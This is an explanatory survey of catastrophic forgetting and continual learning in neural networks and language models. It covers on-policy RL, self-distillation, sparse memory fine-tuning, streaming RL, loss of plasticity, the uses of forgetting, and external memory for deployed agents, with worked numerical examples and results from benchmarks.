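A developer can also reduce forgetting by choosing different training examples for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that people or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called on-policy training because the examples come from the current version of the model.

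In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the old model leads to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model gives one right answer a probability of 30%, another right answer 10%, and wrong answers 60%. If a correct answer multiplies the probability by 9, the new values are 64%, 21% and 14%. The second right answer is still a third as likely as the first. Supervised fine-tuning on a third right answer that the old model almost never gave would instead move nearly all the probability to that one.

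*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a language model with 3 billion weights. The model learned mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools in separate runs, with dozens of settings. With reinforcement learning, its scores on six benchmarks of older tasks stayed almost unchanged as it improved on the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, its scores on older tasks fell as it improved, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Reinforcement learning kept the model close to its original version without a penalty for moving away from it.

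They then looked for something that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The divergence between the old and new models predicted it consistently, even when measured only on the new task, so a developer can measure it without any old data. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes didn't predict forgetting consistently, which counts against the idea behind weight penalties.

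In the image network's new task, any even digit was a correct answer for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose the old network is shown a 4 and gives 60% probability to 4, 10% to 8 and 30% to 9. The smallest change that makes it always right is to move the 30% from 9 to the even digits. Training it to answer with an arbitrary correct label, such as 2, would require moving all of the probability. Supervised training on the labels that needed the smallest change caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training target is from the old model's own answers, and reinforcement learning is one way to keep it close.

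Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They also tested whether the model's own answers still help if it writes them only once. The original model answered every question before training, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct answers. The fine-tuned model still forgot much more than one trained with reinforcement learning, for similar gains on the new task. Having the model write new answers before each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially.

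Self-generated replay also uses text from the original model, but it succeeds because that text covers everything the model tends to write and is used alongside the new task to preserve what the model knows. Chen and colleagues used the model's old answers as the new task, with nothing to preserve the rest of its knowledge. As the weights change, those answers also stop matching what the model would write.

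They explain the advantage of on-policy training with a simple simulation in which a model's outputs form a probability curve along a line. One hump represents the old knowledge and another the new task. If the model can form only one hump, it has to leave the old one to learn the new task, and training on its own outputs loses slightly more of the overlap with the old hump than supervised training does (0.70 against 0.64). If the model has two humps, supervised training pulls probability away from the old one to cover the new task and loses 0.12 of the overlap, while on-policy training moves the nearer hump to the new task and leaves the other almost intact. Large language models are probably more like the second case.

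Researchers still disagree about why reinforcement learning stays closer to the old model than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal cite a study from the same year that attributes this to wrong answers, which reinforcement learning makes less likely and supervised fine-tuning never shows the model. They tested this explanation with a version of reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers, and it also stayed close to the old model.

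Rare knowledge remains a weak point because the formula keeps the ratio between right answers only if training includes all of them, and in practice it includes a small sample. If a right answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model writes eight answers per question, there is a 0.8% chance that it appears among them. Meanwhile, the common right answers become more likely. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that reinforcement learning can suppress rare but useful lines of reasoning in this way. For the same reason, a model can't learn a new date by reinforcement if it never guesses it. The benchmarks in these studies test common sense, coding, instruction following and widely known facts, so they can't show whether a model kept a date it read on one page.

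### Using the model as its own teacher

Many tasks have examples of good answers but no program to score new ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples for on-policy training with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets the question and an example answer, while the student gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.

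On a test of using software tools, a model with 7 billion weights got 42% right by itself and 100% when shown an example. In self-distillation, the model that sees the example acts as the teacher. This teacher stayed closer to the original model than a conventionally fine-tuned one did, with a divergence of 0.68 instead of 1.26. When the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with supervised fine-tuning.

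Self-distillation can also teach new facts, which reinforcement learning struggles to do. The researchers tested this with Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The test included direct questions about the facts and questions that depended on them less directly, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
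|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Reading the right article for each question | 91% | 100% |

The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt, and a 3-billion-weight model did worse with it than with supervised fine-tuning. Models trained this way still lost some older abilities.

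*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer. After training on programming problems, the model averaged 42.4% on older tests, compared with 41.8% for standard reinforcement learning and 41.4% for supervised training on the teacher's answers. These gaps are small, and the comparison covers only one new task.

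This second method did much worse over longer sequences. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. After the first stage, the model's competition mathematics score had risen from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for standard reinforcement learning. After all four stages, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version with a faster-moving teacher fell to near zero after the third stage. Standard reinforcement learning gained less in the first two stages but ended above the original model in every category.

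The likely cause is that self-distillation trains on every token of an answer. This speeds up learning but also reinforces the teacher's mistakes and formatting habits, which then pass to the next teacher. Updating the teacher only every ten steps repaired much of the damage in a test on mathematics alone. Training on the model's own answers is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in their tasks and in the information the teacher has, but the longer sequence is closer to what a continually learning model would face.

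Wang and colleagues also found that old skills suffered most when they were moderately similar to the new task, while very similar and very different skills mostly improved. Accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 62.9% to between 55.9% and 61.6% after self-distillation on any one of the four subjects, but stayed above 62% after standard reinforcement learning. Evron and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models, where a single round of training causes the most forgetting when the angle between the tasks is 45°.

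### Changing only a few memory slots

Another strategy is to let a few weights change freely and freeze the rest, whereas weight penalties let every weight change a little. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using a language model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory layer in the middle. The layer is a table with a million slots, each holding 1,024 adjustable numbers. For every token, the model looks up the 128 slots that best match its current internal state and adds a weighted mix of their contents to its computation.

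Updating every slot that a new text uses still caused forgetting, because some slots help with grammar and other general tasks. The researchers therefore chose slots with a score borrowed from search engines:

score = (slot's share of lookups in this batch) × log( (B + 1) / (b + 1) )

B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, and b is how many of those batches use the slot. Suppose the new text uses two slots equally often, but 900 of the web batches use the first and only 3 use the second. The logarithm is then 0.1 for the first slot and 5.5 for the second, so the second scores over 50 times higher. Training then changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores, or about 0.05% of the table.

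The researchers taught models 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and filled each batch with rewordings of the fact being taught. They then tested the models on older questions from a different dataset.

| Method | Drop in score on old questions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts, and it also forgot less when the models learned from a stream of 1,824 Wikipedia passages. The percentages describe drops from a low starting point, though. In a separate set of runs, models that had hardly changed scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on the old questions. The optimizer contributed too. The sparse method forgot less with plain gradient descent than with a variant of Adam, while full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less with plain gradient descent only when they also learned less.

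Most existing models lack a memory layer, which normally has to be there from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports adding such layers to already trained models, which then learned new facts quickly with little forgetting. Full fine-tuning taught the models less and badly damaged their mathematical ability.

The method may suit facts better than skills. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, an opinion piece from the AI hosting company Baseten, argue that sparse updates work when knowledge is separable, but that networks generalize well because they reuse the same features everywhere. Existing results don't settle this, because Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, where a system could instead look up the document. They name reasoning and coding as the next things to try.

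Even among facts, the scoring rule favors common knowledge over rare knowledge. A slot that none of the 1,000 web batches use gets the highest possible logarithm, 6.9, and the rule treats it as free to overwrite. A slot that holds the date of one lighthouse repair would almost certainly get the same score. Whether the date survives depends on whether new texts happen to use that slot, and learning 1,000 facts at 500 slots each makes up to 500,000 changes to a table with a million slots. Lin and colleagues suggest giving more protection to any slot that the old material uses at all, but only someone who still has the rare pages can record which slots they use.

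## When is forgetting useful?

A learner with limited capacity in a changing environment may do better if it discards some of its knowledge, and some researchers think that every real learner is in that position. Weight penalties, self-generated replay and sparse updates, however, are all based on the assumption that forgetting is harmful.

### A world larger than any learner

In a 2024 workshop paper, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is far more complicated than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it. Since no approximation is good everywhere, the agent has to keep updating its approximation to suit the part of the world it faces now.

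Suppose a learner predicts the temperature with a single adjustable number, in a place where every year has 180 days at 20 degrees followed by 180 days at 0 degrees. Trained on all past records in mixed order, it settles at 10 and is wrong by 10 degrees every day, a mean squared error of 100. A second learner moves its number a tenth of the way toward each new reading, so it forgets the winter every summer. It is off by 20 degrees on the first day of each season but by less than 1 degree after a month, and its mean squared error is about 12. Forgetting helps here only because the learner is so small. With two numbers and a calendar, it could store both temperatures and never be wrong.

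The big world hypothesis implies that a real agent can't escape its limits by growing. Earlier formal versions imposed a limit on the agent, whereas *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* derives a limit for an agent of any capacity from the fact that the agent is part of its environment. According to Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, a monograph by Yueyang Liu, Saurabh Kumar, Benjamin Van Roy and others concludes that an AI system must forget some information to keep learning. This fits the theorems on perfect memory, which imply that a learner that never forgets may need far more storage than its weights provide.

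This argument for forgetting concerns what an agent can hold in its weights, and it is much weaker as a reason to delete data. A disk holds far more than the weights do, and a developer with dated temperature records can train the two-number learner whenever there is room for it. The argument is strongest for an agent that has to learn on its own with little storage, which is the kind Sutton and Javed want to build.

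According to Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founded Oak Lab to develop agents that learn continually from their own experience. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. They consider synthetic training data "a big mistake," and Sutton estimates that large language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method described below. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines a design by Sutton in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts as it learns. In principle this could protect important weights, much as elastic weight consolidation does. The experimental evidence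 comes from much smaller systems.

### Reinforcement learning without a replay buffer

In streaming reinforcement learning, the agent updates its weights once after each action, using only what just happened, and then discards that experience. The standard algorithms keep experience for longer. DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and SAC, a common choice for controlling robots, can store a million past steps. PPO collects a few thousand before it learns from them.

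Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, cut these buffers to a single step and tested the algorithms on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Even with only the best of 30 settings counted on each task, median performance was close to that of random actions. Two older algorithms designed for streaming also failed when combined with deep networks.

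One reason is that a single update can be far too large. These agents estimate the value of each situation, meaning the future reward they can expect from it. After every step, the agent computes an error:

δ = r + γ V(next) − V(now)

The error in the agent's estimate is δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward it just received, V is its estimate of future reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If V(now) is 10, r is 1, V(next) is 12 and γ is 0.99, then δ is 2.88, so the estimate was too low. A plain gradient step changes the estimate by about α δ |g|², where α is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the estimate. With α at 0.1, the change is 0.29 if |g|² is 1, but 28.8, ten times the error, if |g|² is 100. Such overshoots partly average out in a large batch, but a single one can ruin an agent that learns from a stream.

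Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Sutton co-wrote, decide how much the estimate should change and then work out the learning rate that achieves it:

α = η / |g|²

With η at 0.5, the estimate rises by about 1.44 in both cases. Elsayed and colleagues' method, Stream-X, limits the steps differently. It divides each weight's update by a slowly fading record of that weight's largest recent update, and it also rescales the inputs, rewards and activations. Both methods still keep some memory of the past, in a running sum of recent gradients that shrinks by about a fifth at every step, so that a reward can also reinforce the actions that led up to it.

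With these changes, streaming agents often matched the buffered algorithms. One agent learned the video game *Pong* from screen images on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, whereas a buffer of a million small frames would take about a gigabyte. The agent won about 45% of its games at first and 97% by the end.

Streaming also saves computation. Sharifnassab and colleagues estimate that one SAC update takes about 140 times as much computation as one of theirs. With equal total computation, their agent scored 5,513 on a simulated four-legged walker and SAC scored 144, and the streaming agent also scored higher on the other five tasks. But this budget gave SAC only about 36,000 steps of experience, against 5 million for the streaming agent. A simulator can easily generate more experience, but a physical robot needs time for every step, and an agent that uses each step once learns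 little from it. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) try to get more from each step by also training the agent to predict its own future internal states, and their agents consistently beat earlier streaming ones.

Some robots could combine the two kinds of training. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a conventional method, then suddenly disabled a leg, moved its goals or made the floor slippery. The robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt. The table shows the best success rate each method reached, averaged over five runs.

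| Method | Disabled leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, learning from batches | 49% | 9% | 4% |
| Streaming with Adam | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| Streaming with limited steps | 97% | 66% | 37% |
| Same, with normalized activations | 86% | 85% | 68% |

These are peaks. The averages over the adaptation period were lower, at 54%, 44% and 28% for the version in the last row. The methods did worse at handling objects. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a new place reached 78%, then fell to about 20%. A humanoid robot with impaired joints reached only about 25%, up from 8%. Vitchutripop and colleagues deliberately left forgetting out of their study, so they did not test whether the robot could still walk normally if its leg recovered. Their results show that an agent can adapt without stored experience, but not that discarding it helped.

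### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for a very long time can gradually lose its ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, call this loss of plasticity. In one of their tests, a network learned to tell two kinds of photographs apart, then two new kinds, and so on for 2,000 pairs. With some learning rates, its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the end, which is about the accuracy of a simple linear model. This drop is different from catastrophic forgetting, because accuracy was measured only on the pair the network had just learned.

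Their remedy, continual backpropagation, deliberately erases a little of the network as it trains. For each unit (an artificial neuron), the program keeps a running average of

usefulness = size of the unit's activation × total size of its outgoing weights

Suppose one unit has an average activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 4, and another has 0.01 and 3. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 2 and 0.03. Every so often, the program gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. It then doesn't reset them again for a while, so that they have time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning. Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting learning needs a source of random variation as well as gradient descent. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2025), by some of the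 same researchers, describes a newer method that resets single weights instead of whole units.

The usefulness score reflects recent data, so a unit that matters only for rare or old material scores low. The robot experiments show a drawback of this kind. Among the streaming versions, the one with continual backpropagation lost the most performance while conditions were still familiar, but it was the first to recover meaningfully after the goals moved. Continual backpropagation therefore addresses the loss of plasticity, but it is much less clear how it would cure catastrophic forgetting, as Sutton suggests it would.

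Dohare and colleagues (2024) considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since tested models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding the token table. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

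At first, practice on other languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese, by about 0.5% for a model with 53 million weights and over 1.5% for the largest. Every model eventually got worse again. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted a curve to the point at which it began:

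T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by only about 77%. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula puts the start of the decline at about 9 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would already be past that point. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested, although Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite separate work in which models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The effect is also small in these experiments, and the researchers had to choose their test points carefully to measure when it began.

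Why these networks stop learning is unknown, and it may not be because they retain too much. Weights tended to grow, some units became nearly inactive, and the attention in whole layers stopped being useful, but none of these changes matched the decline in every model. Several proposed remedies remove some of what a network has stored. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that stronger weight decay makes models more adaptable but raises their pretraining loss. Weight decay also erases traces of old knowledge.

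Keeping the corpus does not prevent loss of plasticity. The researchers also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mix of all eight languages, and these lost plasticity too, though the largest of the three took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its starting level, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. But a developer with the corpus can restart from new random weights without losing any data, while a learner that discarded its data would lose everything it knows if it restarted.

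Stored data can also make change less abrupt. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most plasticity experiments switch tasks suddenly, while real change is often slow, as when a word like "sick" gains a new meaning and keeps the old one. When they made the transitions gradual, networks lost substantially less plasticity. They argue that weights can follow a good solution as it moves a little at a time, but may get stuck in a poor one when it jumps. One of their methods is a form of replay that requires the old examples, because it trains on a mixture of the old and new datasets and slowly raises the share of the new one.

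More plasticity does not always help a learner. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that adding continual backpropagation generally did not improve on the standard algorithm in simulated control tasks with natural, continual changes. The paper interprets this as a sign that those agents needed more stability.

### Replacing facts that have changed

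Old data can be wrong as well as useless. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot on a floor that switched between high grip and almost none every 2 million steps. SAC's buffer held the last million steps, so half a million steps after a switch, half of the data it replayed still came from the old floor.

SAC learned to walk on the first floor, collapsed at the first switch and never recovered. The streaming agent, which has no buffer, recovered every time. Between its first and fifth visits to each floor, its score rose by about 850 points on the high-grip floor and 1,000 on the slippery one. Stale data can explain only part of SAC's failure. A million steps after each switch, SAC's buffer held only data from the current floor, and SAC still failed. Smaller buffers helped only in some periods. PPO, which stored just 2,048 steps, avoided the collapse but didn't improve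 from visit to visit as the streaming agent did. Elsayed and colleagues can't separate the effect of having no buffer from that of their other changes, or tell whether their agent remembered each floor or relearned it.

A language model can have the same trouble with text. Suppose a lighthouse changes its opening time from nine to ten, and a corpus contains 900 pages with the old time and 100 with the new one. A model trained on undated pages in mixed order will give "nine" a probability of about 90%. A model that learns from the pages as they are published will end up favoring "ten," because the latest training overwrites the rest.

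A developer who has stored the pages can get the right answer without relying on forgetting, by removing the old pages or putting a date at the top of every page. With dates, the model can learn both the old and new versions of a fact and when each applied, so it can also answer questions about the past. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned to use a similar marker, though not for dates. Finding out which pages are out of date takes work because many have no reliable date. Overwriting avoids this work, but it can also remove facts that are still correct, as happened with home towns in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

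There is some evidence that animals benefit from this kind of forgetting. Jonathan Epp, Paul Frankland and colleagues reported in 2016 that increasing the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus of mice weakened their existing memories, and that the mice then learned new information more easily, but only if it conflicted with the old. Reducing the growth of new neurons made old memories more stable and conflicting information harder to learn.

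Other neuroscience gives forgetting a smaller role. In *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues review evidence that the brain constantly replaces synapses, and that the neurons responding to a familiar place or smell slowly change while the animal's behavior stays the same. They compare the replacement of synapses to the resets that keep artificial networks able to learn. Unchecked, it would erase memories, so the brain must somehow maintain them. They regard the drift as a byproduct of balancing old and new learning, not a benefit in itself. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) describes a computer model in which inhibitory neurons control where synapses may change, so that overlapping groups of neurons can learn new things and keep the old.

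### Learning the pattern instead of the wording

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in October 2025 that language models remember too much. He thinks people's poor memory for exact wording forces them to look for general patterns, while a model that can recite its training data has less need to. He would like a "cognitive core," a fairly small model that reasons well, knows little and looks facts up. Blake Richards and Paul Frankland made a similar case for animals in 2017, arguing that memory exists to guide decisions and that forgetting the details of single events keeps an animal from relying too heavily on circumstances that won't recur.

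There is evidence for this in artificial networks. Liu and Mou cite a 2020 study by Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams, who found that networks that start from previously trained weights learn faster but do worse on unseen examples than networks that start fresh. A common explanation is that the earlier training left behind memorized details that the later training built on. Ash and Adams's remedy was to shrink all the weights toward zero and add a little random noise before training on new data:

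θ ← s θ + noise, with s between 0 and 1

Deliberate forgetting is meant to blur memorized details and keep the stronger, more general features. Models trained by Morris and colleagues also generalized better once they had more text than they could memorize.

But a weaker memory can also make patterns harder to find. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, small models failed to learn rare patterns because they forgot the first examples too soon. Forgetting a detail therefore helps if the model will never need it again, but hurts if the detail is one of the first examples of a pattern the model has not yet learned. A model usually can't tell which is the case when it first sees the detail.

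Developers can also discourage memorization without making the model forget. They can remove duplicate pages, or skip some tokens in each passage as Hernández-Cano and colleagues did. Karpathy's proposal depends on the facts staying available outside the model.

Each of these methods involves a guess about what will matter later. Suppose a developer suppresses word-for-word recall and then finds that lawyers need the model to quote statutes exactly. If the developer stored the corpus, they can train on the statutes again, this time with the ordinary loss. But if the statutes appeared once in a stream and nobody saved them, the developer needs another copy, which may not exist.

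## Do deployed models keep what they knew?

Whether a deployed model keeps what it knew depends on what its developer does with the weights after release. Most developers freeze them, but a few now update them while the model is in service, sometimes several times a day. Developers also eventually replace almost every model, and the successor may lack facts or abilities that the old version had.

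### Frozen weights and external memory

A deployed model with frozen weights keeps everything it learned in training. If it could give the date of the lighthouse repair at release, it still can. Its behavior may still change, because the developer can rewrite the hidden instructions it receives or change the software around it. Its knowledge also goes out of date. If the lighthouse changes its opening hours, the model will keep giving the old ones.

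A frozen model also retains nothing from use. If a user mentions the new hours, the model can use them for the rest of that conversation because they are in its context window, the text it can process at one time. The model won't have them in the next conversation unless software has stored them outside the weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both kinds of learning with one rule:

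(θ_next, s_next) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, e for new experience, and s for everything the system keeps outside the weights. The harness is the software that manages s, feeds text to the model and carries out its actions. When the weights are frozen, θ_next equals θ, so the system can learn only by changing s.

The simplest way to carry information between sessions is with notes. The model writes down what to keep, and the harness puts the notes into the context window at the start of every later session. This stops working when the notes grow too long. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, point out that long contexts take more computation to process and that models perform worse as the context grows.

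Retrieval avoids this by loading only passages that seem relevant. A program converts each stored passage into a vector (a list of numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the nearest vectors, and copies the matching passages into the context window.

A system can also save activations, such as the keys and values a model computes for each token in every layer. The model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and the values to bring in their content. With these saved, it can resume a document where it left off without rereading it. Dorovatas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models reused earlier reasoning better from saved keys and values than from text summaries.

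The drawback is that keys and values take up much more space than the text. For each token, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 computes a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every one of its 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to 131 kilobytes per token, while the token's text takes about 4 bytes. A day's conversation of 10,000 tokens would take up about 40 kilobytes as text and 1.3 gigabytes as keys and values.

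| What the system stores | Capacity | Deleting one item | Use by a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Grows with the number of items | Easy | Yes |
| Saved activations | Grows with the number of items | Easy | Rarely, unless it is a copy of the same model |
| A small extra network that keeps training | Fixed by the network's size | Hard | Difficult |

Storing memories in an extra network brings back catastrophic forgetting, because the memories share weights and can overwrite one another. Dorovatas and colleagues note that this only moves the problem to another part of the system.

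### Why saved activations go stale

Saved activations go out of date if the model keeps training, because training changes the internal code they are stored in. The system also finds memories by matching codes, so old memories become harder to find as well as to read. This is why Millidge thinks long-term memory and continual learning work against each other. The system could refresh every memory after each change, but that work grows with the number of memories, and the advantage of a long-term store is that it can mostly be left alone.

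Suppose a system files each memory under a direction on a flat plane. A memory about a lighthouse is at 0° and one about ferries is at 60°. A question about the lighthouse produces a query at 0° and finds the right memory. The model then trains on new material, and its internal code rotates by 40°. The same question now produces a query at 40°, which is 40° from the lighthouse memory but 20° from the ferry memory, so the system returns the ferry memory. The lighthouse memory's content is also in the old code, so the model might misread it even if the system found it.

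If the system kept the original text, it can repair this by running both passages through the updated model, which places them at 40° and 100°. The question then matches the lighthouse passage again. The words are a fixed interface between the old model and the new one. Millidge's example of such an interface is human language. Two people have different and changing internal representations, but they can talk because each translates to and from shared words that change slowly.

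Millidge suggests other partial remedies. Two parts of a system that communicate often will stay compatible, because training corrects them when they drift apart. A learner can also slow down changes to its basic representations once they are good enough. Neither helps much with a memory that goes unused for years. Freezing the whole interface doesn't work either, because a memory system has to keep accepting new items.

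Millidge uses the argument to explain some oddities of human memory. People may forget their early childhood because the brain was changing its codes fastest then. They may picture an old friend in a distant memory as the friend looks now because the memory holds a pointer to "my friend" instead of an image. Rusty skills come back quickly with practice, which resembles the savings that researchers found in small networks. Millidge calls all this mostly speculation, and each of these effects could have other causes.

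The argument about machines is stronger because it follows from how the systems work. As long as a model's weights stay frozen, it can read the activations it saved. When the weights change, those activations become less reliable, depending on how much the model's internal representations have changed. A successor with a different design may not be able to load them at all.

Text has its own weaknesses. A note contains only what the model selected to record, and a newer model may interpret an ambiguous note differently. Notes also go out of date, and one with old opening hours is more likely to mislead because it stays readable.

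### Do agents learn from their notes?

A good memory should make an agent better at its work, and several groups tested this in 2026. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks in which experience should help. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. The database has odd conventions, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, so an agent that remembers them can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, which makes some of what the agent learned wrong. In another task, the agent maps radio transmitters from 90 scans and has to remember those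 that go silent for long stretches.

Putting problems from an existing test in sequence would not work, because solving one may not help with the next. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives competition mathematics problems as an example.

A high score could come from ability the model already had. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start on every problem, and compare the average rewards:

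gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The best system gained about that much. The table also gives an overall score, which uses the same formula but compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory.

| Memory | Model | Gain | Overall score | Cost per run |
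|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarizes older history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
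| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. The notepad and ACE results support this. The Mem0 result is less clear because Mem0 gained as much as the full history with the same model at the same cost, and the difference in overall score is within the margin of error.

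Keeping the full history may also work only because the sequences are short, with at most 90 problems. A longer job would overflow the context window, and Asawa does not present full history as the eventual solution. The tested models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and none of the systems updated its weights.

The gain on the first problem after the environment changes measures how well the agent carries over old knowledge, and the gain on later problems measures how fast it adapts. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried knowledge over best. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing, so most of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

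Asawa describes two of the failures. An agent forecasting sales took feedback as a sign that its forecast was too high, so it lowered the forecast. When the next feedback seemed to show that it had gone too low, the agent went back to the original forecast instead of settling in between. Another agent dismissed useful definitions in its notepad as belonging to a different study, although they applied. Both agents had enough storage and had the information they needed in some form.

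*SCLATE* (2026) reports better results for memory. It tested ten models with ten combinations of harness and memory, and every combination with memory beat the same harness without it. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had its own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Eight of those involved Hermes, a harness that already keeps good notes.

An agent's stored notes on one kind of task can interfere with its performance on another, much as new training does. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave agents a stream of code repair tasks from several families. Storing lessons by family, and retrieving them only for tasks in that family, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of 27 streams, agents with separated memory scored 0.063 higher than agents with shared memory and 0.055 higher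 than agents that never updated their memory, so sharing memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

Separating memories more finely does not always help. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu (2026) found that some designs that applied experience well to new tasks also forgot severely. Hu concludes that external memory turns forgetting into a problem of how to store and retrieve memories.

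Results also depend on how the tasks are related. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built controlled streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks reuse parts of earlier solutions, and compared them with ordinary streams that don't guarantee any overlap. The ordinary streams barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled streams separated them more clearly, at least in how well they picked up new things. On ordinary streams and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. This is a reason to be careful with claims that an agent "learns on the job," since the benefit may depend on how similar the jobs are.

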